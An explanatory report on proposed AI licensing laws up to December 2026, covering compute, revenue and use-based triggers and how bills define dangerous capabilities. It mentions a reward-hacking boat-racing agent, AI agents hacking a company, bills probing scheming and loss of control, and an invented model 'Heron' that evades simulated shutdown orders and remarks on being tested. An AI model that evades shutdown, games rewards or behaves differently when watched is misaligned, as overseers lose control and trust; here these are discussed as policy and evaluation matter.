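# Licensing AI training and deployment when the technical tests do not yet exist

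## What a licensing law for AI is, and which tests are missing

A licensing law forbids an activity unless a regulator has approved the applicant. Most countries treat driving, nuclear power and new medicines this way. The regulator can refuse a licence, attach conditions to it, or revoke it later. A licensing law for artificial intelligence would make it illegal to train or deploy a powerful model without first getting a regulator's approval. Proposals usually cover frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

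Politicians and AI companies have argued about AI licensing laws since 2023. The difficulty is partly political and partly technical. An official who has to approve or reject a model needs some way to tell a safe one from a dangerous one, and there is no agreed test for many of the dangers that worry people most. A legislature that wants to act now has to write the law without those tests.

### How a licence differs from the alternatives

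The New York Assembly's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act* (2025), a state bill, is a simple example of AI licensing. It lists ten kinds of "high-risk" system, from software that manages health care to software that steers vehicles, and would forbid anyone to operate one in the state without a licence. The state could refuse a licence if the applicant's "ethics, experience, character and general fitness" do not command the confidence of the community. New York law uses much the same wording for people who want to lend money. This standard lets an official judge a company without measuring what its model can do.

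A registration requirement can be worded almost identically to a licensing requirement. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, would bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file at the Commerce Department. But the statement contains little beyond the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives the department no general power to reject it. A company may go ahead once it has filed the statement and paid the fee, and the penalty for failing to do so is $10,000 a day.

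An audit sends an outsider into a company to check its conduct. The FRONTIER Act requires a yearly audit of whether a large developer has followed its own published safety plan. For developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, it also requires continuing assessment of whether the plan is any good. The organisations that make this second assessment need a federal licence, but the models do not. A bad report does not by itself stop a model, but if the assessors find an imminent catastrophic risk, they must refer it within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who may order the developer to suspend work.

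That emergency power differs from a licence in who has to act first. A developer who needs a licence must wait for the regulator, while one subject only to stop orders can carry on until the government assembles the evidence and acts. A draft bill from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, would put an even heavier burden on the government. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage.

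Courts decide liability after an injury has happened, so no test needs to have predicted it. Much of this law already exists. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* describes how English private law could hold employers, professionals and product makers responsible for damage done with AI. Bills in Congress would add new grounds for suing over hacking by AI agents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Supporters of licensing usually reply that damages only work when somebody can pay for the harm, an argument that Common Dreams' opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* makes forcefully. This argument holds up well for catastrophes but less well for ordinary accidents.

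Under an outright prohibition, developers cannot apply for a licence. ControlAI, a British campaign group, drafted the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* for Parliament. The bill would make it a crime to develop an AI system able to seriously damage national security by neutralising or evading the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. No official could grant an exception, and individuals would face up to life in prison.

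### Where in a model's life a licence could attach

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and the United States already licenses some exports of them. Exporters need permission from the US Commerce Department to sell advanced AI chips to China. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped by then. Chips are easy to count, and officials can license their export without predicting what a particular model will do. These licences do not cover sales inside the United States. ControlAI's draft also regulates access to computing power, but it would do so by requiring designated British suppliers to record who their customers are, how much computing power they use and what they use it for.

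The next stage is training, in which a developer runs huge amounts of data through the chips to set the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Legislators measure the amount of computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps. A training licence lets the regulator act before a dangerous model exists, but this also means there is no model to test. The regulator can examine the plan, the developer's security and perhaps the behaviour of an earlier model, and must guess at the rest. The New York bill mostly avoids this problem because it requires a licence at the development stage only for autonomous weapons.

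Before any customer sees a finished model, the company may use it internally to write code or help build its successor. A law that applies only from public release does not cover any of this. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to report on the risks of internal use every three months, unless they agree another schedule, and its emergency orders would also cover internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed on 30 November 2026 that developers assess the risks before they train advanced models or deploy them internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

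Hosted release, in which customers send requests to a model that stays on its developer's or a partner's computers, is the most natural stage at which to require a deployment licence. The regulator can examine a finished model, and the developer can still cut off access if granting the licence turns out to be a mistake.

Anyone can download, copy and alter an open-weights model, so a regulator who later revokes its licence cannot recall the copies. The New York bill would require a developer to get written authorisation before letting the code of a high-risk system spread beyond control, and would make a wilful breach a felony. The bill refers to source code, however, and does not mention weights, which a person needs to run someone else's model.

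Models also change after release. Under the New York bill, a licensee needs the state's written consent before putting a modification or upgrade into use. The state has thirty business days to answer and may extend that once by the same period. If it does not answer, the change is allowed, whereas a licence normally requires explicit approval. Minor "updates" need no consent, but the bill defines an update to include any change intended to improve performance, so a developer could classify many changes as updates. The FRONTIER Act counts computing power spent on adapting a model towards the total that determines whether it is a frontier model.

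### The tests a regulator would need

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. To test hacking, for example, testers build a mock computer network with known weaknesses, then give the model the tools a human attacker would have and a goal, such as reading a protected file. They run many attempts and record how often the model succeeds and how much help it needs. The result is a score on those tasks under those conditions. Before the score can support a legal decision, someone must also set a pass mark and give reasons to believe that the score predicts what the model will do outside the laboratory.

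Hacking is one of the easier capabilities to test, because a break-in either works or it doesn't. Others in the bills are much harder. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a Senate bill on compulsory testing that would have the government probe for incidents including "scheming behavior" and loss of control. ControlAI's draft names the ability to manipulate people into serious harm and to acquire money independently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would outlaw any system capable enough to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". Nobody can test that capability in full, and there is no agreement on which smaller task could stand in for it.

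This matters more in a statute than in a company's internal policy. Before people act, they must be able to learn from the law what it forbids, especially when the penalty is prison. ControlAI's draft shows how hard that is. It would have ministers prescribe precautions against "material" improvement in the listed skills, meaning improvement that a person with relevant expertise would consider a meaningful increase on the evidence available at the time. Ministers may later specify evaluation methods and thresholds, but the results would count only as evidence. A developer deciding whether to start a training run therefore cannot look up whether the resulting improvement would be material. The definition matters because the draft also presumes a substantial risk of developing superintelligence whenever someone's work has produced a material improvement.

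The other bills deal with the missing tests in different ways. The Senate testing bill uses the amount of computation in training as a proxy for danger, because it is easy to measure, and covers any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. New York's bill lists uses and vets applicants. The FRONTIER Act sets a broad standard, that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and invites would-be inspectors to propose their own benchmarks for judging whether a developer meets it. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this approach, defends it by arguing that AI is hard to measure and that a testing method written into statute would soon be out of date. Fathom seems right about the problem, but the Commerce Department must find every element of an inspector's plan adequate before issuing a licence, and to do that well it needs much of the knowledge that Congress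 lacked. The bill therefore passes the problem of the missing test to a department that can revise its answer more quickly than Congress can.

### From the 2023 proposals to December 2026

The idea reached mainstream politics in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. That September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, published a framework that included licensing by an independent body. In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, wrote a complete model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, under which a federal agency would issue permits.

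The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for general-purpose models instead of requiring permits. That September, California's governor vetoed S.B. 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. The state laws that followed mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that the most demanding state proposals failed while those close to existing industry practice passed.

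Pressure to regulate AI returned in 2026. In April Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities. The White House considered a government review before release and in June settled on a voluntary one, according to CSIS. Also in June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes its main bargain as licensed auditors for the largest developers in exchange for a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build models. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that the sponsors then split the draft so that each part could go to the right committee. The safety part became the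 FRONTIER Act, which had five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Over the summer, AI agents from OpenAI hacked another company, Hugging Face. In September, the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slower pace and President Trump dismissed them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Proposed bans on superintelligence reached Parliament and Congress that month. The American bill would also require developers to get a licence, in the form of federal approval, before deploying advanced systems. This requirement would apply once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

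Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Lau and colleagues write that Trahan is now reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Amodei's outline of 30 November would let the government block models that fail independent testing. That would amount to licensing only if developers had to wait for approval.

| Text | Sponsor | Date and status | What it does | Does it license AI? |
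|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act (New York A3356) | Assembly member Clyde Vanel | 27 January 2025; went to the Assembly's science and technology committee | Requires permission to operate high-risk systems and to develop autonomous weapons | Yes |
| Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act | Center for AI Policy | April 2024; a model text for Congress | Creates an agency to issue permits for the AI systems of highest concern | Yes |
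| EU AI Act | European Commission | Law since 2024 | Sets duties according to risk, including testing and risk reduction for the largest models | No, for general-purpose models |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Senators Hawley and Blumenthal | 29 September 2025; Senate Commerce Committee | Makes release conditional on taking part in Energy Department tests | No; it sets no pass mark |
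| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Representatives Obernolte and Trahan | 4 June 2026; discussion draft, later split up | Requires safety plans and audits; freezes some state laws | No; it licenses auditors |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Representative Obernolte, with Trahan and others | 23 July 2026; House Energy and Commerce Committee | Requires registration, audits and outside assessment; allows emergency orders | No; it licenses verifiers |
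| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | Senator Sanders and Representative Casar | 23 September 2026; in committee in both houses | Bans superintelligence and pauses advanced AI until rules exist | In part; approval before deployment |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | Alex Sobel MP; ControlAI wrote the text | 8 September 2026; private member's bill | Makes developing superintelligence a crime; restricts steps towards it | No; it is a prohibition |

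Most of the bills are far from becoming law. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) shows no movement on the Hawley-Blumenthal bill after its referral to committee. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the British government will not support Sobel's bill but is exploring narrower measures. The federal bills lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

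### Who requires prior approval now

As of December 2026, no statute in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom requires developers to get approval before training or releasing a frontier model as such. American officials held back particular models during 2026, but they did so through export controls and negotiation. Older product laws cover some narrower systems. Software that diagnoses disease, for instance, often needs clearance as a medical device. The EU AI Act also provides for outside certification of some biometric systems before sale, but these provisions do not yet fully apply.

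China comes closest to a general licensing requirement. In 2023, its internet regulator and other ministries issued rules that require a security assessment and a filing for generative AI services that could sway public opinion. In practice, officials have treated the filing as an approval they can withhold. These are ministerial rules, not a statute, and they apply only to services for the public, so a company may train a model and use it internally without an assessment or filing. The rules mostly concern what a model may output, which an official can check by asking it questions.

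## Deciding which models need a licence by compute, revenue or use

A licensing law must first specify who needs a licence. Ideally it would cover only dangerous models, but a developer cannot know before training what a model will be able to do. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that a law that applied only after someone found a dangerous ability would also give developers a reason not to look for one.

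Drafters therefore fall back on proxies, which are common in ordinary law. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper on how such rules go wrong, uses an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. "Speed Limit 55" is easier to obey and enforce than "drive safely", even though some people drive safely at 60 and others drive dangerously at 50.

California's 2025 law on frontier models, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year. The department must aim for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify. Training compute and company revenue meet these criteria better than user numbers or lists of uses do. But the measure must also track how dangerous a model is, and most of the argument is about that.

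### Training compute

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing such risk on other grounds, such as its number of parameters or the size of its training data, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*.

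American states set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote New York's RAISE Act and takes effect in January 2027, copies California's definition almost word for word. Illinois has also followed California, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. None of these laws requires a licence, but a licensing law could use the same threshold.

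Developers can work out roughly where a planned model will fall. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives a common estimate for large language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the model.

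Training a model with one trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 FLOP, so the developer needs no licence if the licensing threshold is 10^26 FLOP. Training the same model on 17 trillion tokens takes 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP and does require a licence, even though 13% more text would not be expected to make a safe model dangerous.

Compute estimates are also less exact than the thresholds. The European Commission accepts any estimate that the provider believes to be accurate within 30%. If a provider reports 9 × 10^25 operations, the actual figure could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^25 to 1.17 × 10^26, a range that includes both versions of the model. The California and New York definitions give no margin of error or counting method, so a developer close to the threshold has to choose a method and be ready to defend it.

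The formula suits only dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models are sparse and use a small fraction of their parameters for each token. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion parameters per token, training it on 15 trillion tokens would take about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU threshold. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists complex architectures among the difficulties of estimating compute.

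The other method calculates compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. On the Commission's figures for the H100, a widely used AI chip, 25,000 chips running at half their peak speed would need about 94 days to perform 10^26 operations. An inspector could check such an estimate against a data centre's records without understanding the model, which is much of the appeal of compute as a trigger.

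### What counts towards the total

Developers now do considerable work on a model after its first long training run, and they may train it on text generated by other models. The Commission's guidelines explicitly cover many of these cases, while the state laws leave most of them unresolved.

| Computing spent on | EU guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| The original training run | Counts | Counts |
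| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private training data | Counts, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Training a larger model used for distillation | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Safety testing | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Answering users after release | Outside the count, which covers work before deployment | Not mentioned |

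Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training software rewards success, can push a model over the compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported in mid-2025 that observers estimated all such later training at 10 to 20% of total compute, and that many expected the share to grow. At 10%, the model with 15 trillion tokens totals exactly 10^26, which is not "greater than" the threshold, but at 20% it totals 1.125 × 10^26 and crosses it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) warns developers about this effect. It would be awkward under a training licence, because a developer might need permission halfway through improving a model it had lawfully built without any.

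Sometimes a different company does the extra training. California defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. This seems to exclude a firm that lightly adapts another company's model, but such a firm may still be covered because the total includes the original training run. Cooley advises these firms to check whether they are covered. The EU's rule is clearer: under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than one-third of the original training compute. California's vetoed S.B. 1047 set a fixed threshold for fine-tuning of 3 × 10^25 operations, according to the California State Assembly.

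Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher", is harder to deal with. Training a student with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes only 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under both the EU and American lines, though the student may pick up much of what the teacher can do. The EU guidelines leave out the compute used to train the teacher but count the compute it uses to generate private training text. If a trillion-parameter teacher generated a tenth of the student's text, at roughly two operations per parameter per token, it would add 3 × 10^24 FLOP and put the student over the EU line but still far below the American one.

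New York's original RAISE Act covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. Lawmakers dropped that clause in March 2026, when they brought the act into line with California's law.

None of these laws counts the compute a model uses when it runs, which may be their largest gap. Reasoning models often give better answers when given more time. Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024 that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below S.B. 1047's threshold. They raise the same worry about hundreds of small models working in parallel. A training licence could hardly account for compute used at run time, because users decide how long a model works after the regulator has ruled. A deployment licence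 could cap it.

Automated research also makes it harder to decide which models are covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a model should be covered if an AI system above the threshold designed its architecture. The Commission's guidelines exclude research computing that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". Read literally, that exclusion does not apply when an AI system learns the lesson, although the drafters may not have intended this.

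### How a compute line goes out of date

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* takes its central idea from AI research. In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points, assuming it would score them by racing. Instead, it learned to drive in circles, kept collecting the same bonuses, and never finished the race. A legal rule is "misspecified" in a similar way when it relies on a bad proxy, so that its effects, as courts and officials apply it, no longer serve its purpose.

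The paper's closest precedent is the US control of supercomputer exports. In 1991 the government restricted sales of machines capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon caught up, and officials raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994, to 7,000 million in 1996 and, after several more steps, to 85,000 million in 2000. By then no limit would have worked, because buyers could link unrestricted machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, but the government kept the measure until 2006.

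As chips get cheaper, a growing number of ordinary models cross a fixed compute threshold. As training methods improve, developers can also reach a given capability while staying below it. Raising the threshold deals with the first problem but makes the second worse.

The EU is already struggling with its compute threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP within months. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany had pressed for a higher threshold in 2025, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. As of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to revising it.

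It is harder to say how fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* cites the cost of training a simple image classifier to 93% accuracy, which fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, halving about every six months. But that fall reflects cheaper chips as well as better methods, and the task is easy, so the same rate can't be assumed for the frontier models of 2026. A more recent sign is that OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within a few months of o1's release. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unlikely that o3-mini crossed 10^26 FLOP. Even a modest rate of decline would matter for a fixed compute threshold. If the compute needed halved every year, a developer in 2029 could do with 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP what took 10^26 in 2026.

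The paper proposes avoiding proxies where possible, stating the rule's purpose in its text, reviewing the rule regularly and updating it quickly. Stating the purpose seems the weakest of these remedies when the rule is a numerical threshold. In 1992 Congress wrote a law on home recording with digital audio tape in mind, and its definitions left out music copied from a computer's hard drive. A federal appeals court later refused to stretch those definitions to cover an early MP3 player, while admitting that its decision would gut the act. A court that reads definitions this strictly would be unlikely to apply a threshold of 10^26 operations to a model trained with 9 × 10^25, even if the law's stated purpose supported doing so.

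Quick updating has a better, though uneven, record. The October 2022 chip restrictions led Nvidia to redesign its products to fit just within the limits. The Commerce Department took a year to respond, but its new rule then came into force in less than a week. California's legislators chose a slower process. While narrowing the 2025 bill, they replaced the Attorney General's power to adjust whom it covers with yearly recommendations (California State Assembly, 2025).

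### The case for a crude line

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these criticisms. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats a threshold as a filter for identifying models that need closer scrutiny, and recommends a mechanism for updating it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the large AI companies, would prefer to measure capabilities directly, but its *Issue Brief* calls compute a useful proxy until better measures mature.

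On this view, the threshold only has to pick out a manageable number of models for examination, with little effort and in advance, even if it measures danger poorly. No other proxy does that as early. If the threshold picks out a harmless model, the result is one unnecessary examination.

That seems right for a duty to report or to run tests. A licence makes each mistake more serious, because the developer of a harmless model has to wait for permission. The models below the line are a bigger worry, since nobody examines them. The EU can designate such a model individually. California's legislature acknowledged in its law's opening findings that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks, but left the problem to future legislation. A licensing law that used a crude line would need something like the EU's power to cover individual models below it.

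### Lists of uses

The New York State Assembly's licensing bill, A3356, classifies software by its function and potential harm, and its definitions do not mention computing power. Section 501 starts with any software that "autonomously performs functions traditionally requiring human intelligence". Such software is high-risk if it can significantly harm people's interests, including their emotional and financial ones, and ten listed kinds qualify automatically. The health care entry includes software that stores patient records, and others cover credit scoring, psychological profiling for targeted advertising and systems that "assist" human decision-making in any government agency. The list applies to systems designed to do these things "on purpose or without purpose", so the designer's intent does not matter.

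This wording covers a lot of ordinary software. A clinic's record system that spots duplicate files would plausibly need a licence, as would a credit union's loan-scoring program or a county office's tool for sorting complaints by urgency. The section sets no minimum size or number of users, and the software does not have to use machine learning, since a few hundred hand-written rules can sort complaints autonomously.

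Nevada made a similar mistake in 2011 with the first American law on driverless cars, which defined artificial intelligence as the use of computers to let a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings". Commentators soon noticed that the law covered new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal and replace it. Ball and Ramakrishnan find the same problem in a 2025 Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affected access to jobs. An employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

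Better drafting could fix much of this, for example by covering only final decisions about a loan or a diagnosis. Lists of uses can also cover small models, which a compute threshold misses. Frazier and Reddie (2025) argue in *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* that such models can do harm in sensitive settings. A list of uses can work for licensing particular products, but it is a poor way to decide who may train a frontier model, because a general-purpose model has no settled uses when its training begins. Some of the most worrying risks, such as a tendency to deceive, would also arise during training, and the hospital or bank that later uses the model could do little to detect them.

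### Users, revenue and the company behind the model

The number of users indicates how far a failure could spread. The EU AI Act lets the Commission consider a model's reach when it designates models, and Annex XIII presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the Union. The Joint Research Centre has since published work on reach as a criterion, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). Counting users makes sense when a flaw could disrupt thousands of businesses at once, even if the model has no unusually harmful capabilities. It cannot determine who needs a training licence, because an unfinished model has no users. It also misses models that a company uses only internally, and nobody can reliably count the users of open-weight models.

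Revenue is known in advance, and accountants already check it. California places heavier duties on frontier developers whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An earlier version of the California bill set the threshold at $100 million. New York originally based its threshold on compute spending, at more than $5 million on one model and $100 million in total, but later switched to $500 million in revenue as well.

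These figures protect small companies from costs they cannot bear, but they are a poor measure of danger. A laboratory funded by investors could train the most capable model in the world with no revenue. It would still owe the lighter duties under California's law, because it would have crossed the compute threshold. But it would not need a licence under a law that covered only developers above both the compute and revenue thresholds.

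Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead use spending to decide who is regulated. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Under this approach, which they call entity-based regulation, the law would regulate the company's conduct as a whole, much as American law regulates banks, whose products change quickly and can become dangerous overnight if the bank is badly run. Drug regulation, by contrast, starts from the individual product, which suits an industry where development is slow and a pill does not change after it leaves the factory.

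The best argument for licensing companies by how much they spend is that some risks do not come from any single model. A spy might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Two models that are each below the threshold might be dangerous together. Spending also changes more slowly than technology, and legislators can understand it without technical training.

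The obvious way to avoid a spending threshold is to split the spending between several companies. Courts and regulators already have ways of treating commonly controlled firms as one, and with only five to ten companies at the American frontier, this would be hard to hide. Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that if dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, a law aimed at the biggest spenders will miss most of the people who have those abilities. They admit they have no very good answer, but argue that the leading companies would still need special oversight. Their sample wording also requires technical judgement, because it depends on whether a developer's work has the foreseeable aim of matching or surpassing typical human reasoning.

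Ball and Ramakrishnan also suggest a hybrid, in which training one model above 10^26 FLOP, or spending above a set amount, would bring the whole company under the law. This would close some of the gaps in each trigger, but a licensing law would still have to specify what the licence permits. A single licence for the company might let it train any model. For disclosure, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a developer report any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability, whether or not the developer calls the result a new model. If such decisions also needed permission, someone would have to predict the gain before training began.

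## Defining a dangerous capability in law before it can be measured

A legislature can use compute, revenue or lists of uses to regulate dangerous models without defining what makes them dangerous. The two superintelligence bills of September 2026 do try to define it, although superintelligence has no settled meaning. In January 2026, a speaker in the House of Lords called its definition a subject of "ongoing debate", according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

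The drafters of these bills define a forbidden system by the damage it could do or by comparing it with people. They also list abilities that should serve as warnings, and in one place they rely on what a qualified expert would conclude. An invented model shows how much the choice matters. Suppose that a developer has just trained a model called Heron, and that competent, honest testers report these results:

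| Test | Heron | Its predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| Work samples in 40 professional fields | Beats the median professional in 31 fields and the best one in 12 | 26 and 7 |
| Taking over 20 mock company networks with the usual tools | 10 | 7 |
| The same networks, after specialists spend a month improving the tools | 14 | Not tested |
| Written questions about laboratory work with viruses | Beats 90% of specialists | Beats 80% |
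| Beginners doing that laboratory work with the model's help | No better than beginners with a search engine | Not tested |
| Running a simulated online business alone for 90 days | Turns $1,000 into $9,000 | Turns $1,000 into $4,000 |
| 1,000 simulated orders to shut down | Evades 6, and mentions a possible test in 310 | Evades 4, and mentions a possible test in 120 |
| The developer's own AI research tasks | Completes 30% without help | 12% |

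### The damage a system could do

Section 3 of the British bill covers an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services and police. The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped write the text, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The May 2026 draft refers to a system's "capabilities", while Pinsent Masons and Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) both quote the September bill as using "capability". This probably makes no legal difference, because under the Interpretation Act 1978 the singular normally includes the plural. The discussion of sections 5, 6, 8 and 13 below uses the May draft's wording.

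A definition by effect describes what people fear. It also stays applicable as the technology changes, since it does not depend on how developers built a system or how much computing they used. But nobody can test for the effect directly, because the only conclusive proof that a system can neutralise an army would be for it to do so.

Experts would disagree about what Heron's network tests show. One might say that Heron failed on half of the mock networks, and that an intelligence agency protects its systems far better and has staff who respond to attacks. Another might reply that the developer can run 100,000 copies at once, that a month's work on the tools raised the score from 10 to 14, and that an attacker needs only one way in. Both accept the results but disagree about how closely a mock network resembles a real one. The word "can" in section 3 does not settle this disagreement, because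 the section does not specify how many copies, which tools or how much access to the outside world to assume.

Section 3 also does not require the system to act on its own, so it might cover a hacking tool that criminals fully control. A separate amendment from the group that drafted the bill is narrower. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, it defines superintelligence as AI that can compromise national security on its own, evade human control and destabilise the international order. A system would need all three abilities, since the definition joins them with "and".

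### Comparison with people

The American definition changed within three weeks. The summary that Sanders and Casar issued on 3 September covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. A press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, referred instead to systems that "surpass human intelligence".

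The difference between matching and surpassing human abilities mattered immediately. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model that day, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. That term usually means AI that equals human reasoning, so the summary's wording might have outlawed Astra on the day of its release. When the sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September, they described superintelligence as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. They kept an alternative definition based on the power to destroy or disempower humanity, which has the same problem as section 3.

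Heron beats the median professional in 31 of 40 fields (78%), which is clearly "most domains", but it beats the best professional in only 12 (30%). The sponsors' definition does not specify which humans to compare it with, and both comparisons are reasonable. Heron falls far short of the stricter definition in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which requires AI to be substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

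Whether a system counts as a superintelligence also depends on how the list divides up fields. Suppose programming is one of the 12 fields, out of 40, in which Heron beats the best professional, and an official splits it into 20 specialities, all of which Heron wins. Heron now wins 31 fields out of 59, or 53%, and meets the definition of a superintelligence even though only the list has changed.

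### Lists of warning abilities

Smaller abilities are easier to test. Section 5 of ControlAI's draft lists four "precursor skills": breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as biological weapons. The model must be able to do these things "independently", but under the draft's definition a system still counts as independent if a person supplies money and access or carries out its instructions.

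The laboratory trial is therefore important evidence about Heron, since the beginners were carrying out its instructions. They did no better than people with a search engine, which suggests that Heron can't yet get a dangerous virus made. But the skill covers designing a dangerous technology as well as producing one, and Heron's written answers are better than most specialists'. Experts could therefore reasonably disagree about whether Heron has the skill.

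The money-making skill has the opposite problem, because almost anything qualifies. The definition requires the ability to obtain assets or revenue "sufficient to acquire infrastructure, services, personnel or other resources". Heron's $9,000 would rent a good deal of computing power, as would its predecessor's $4,000, and even $50 would rent a little. A simple trading program that adapts to the market might meet the definition.

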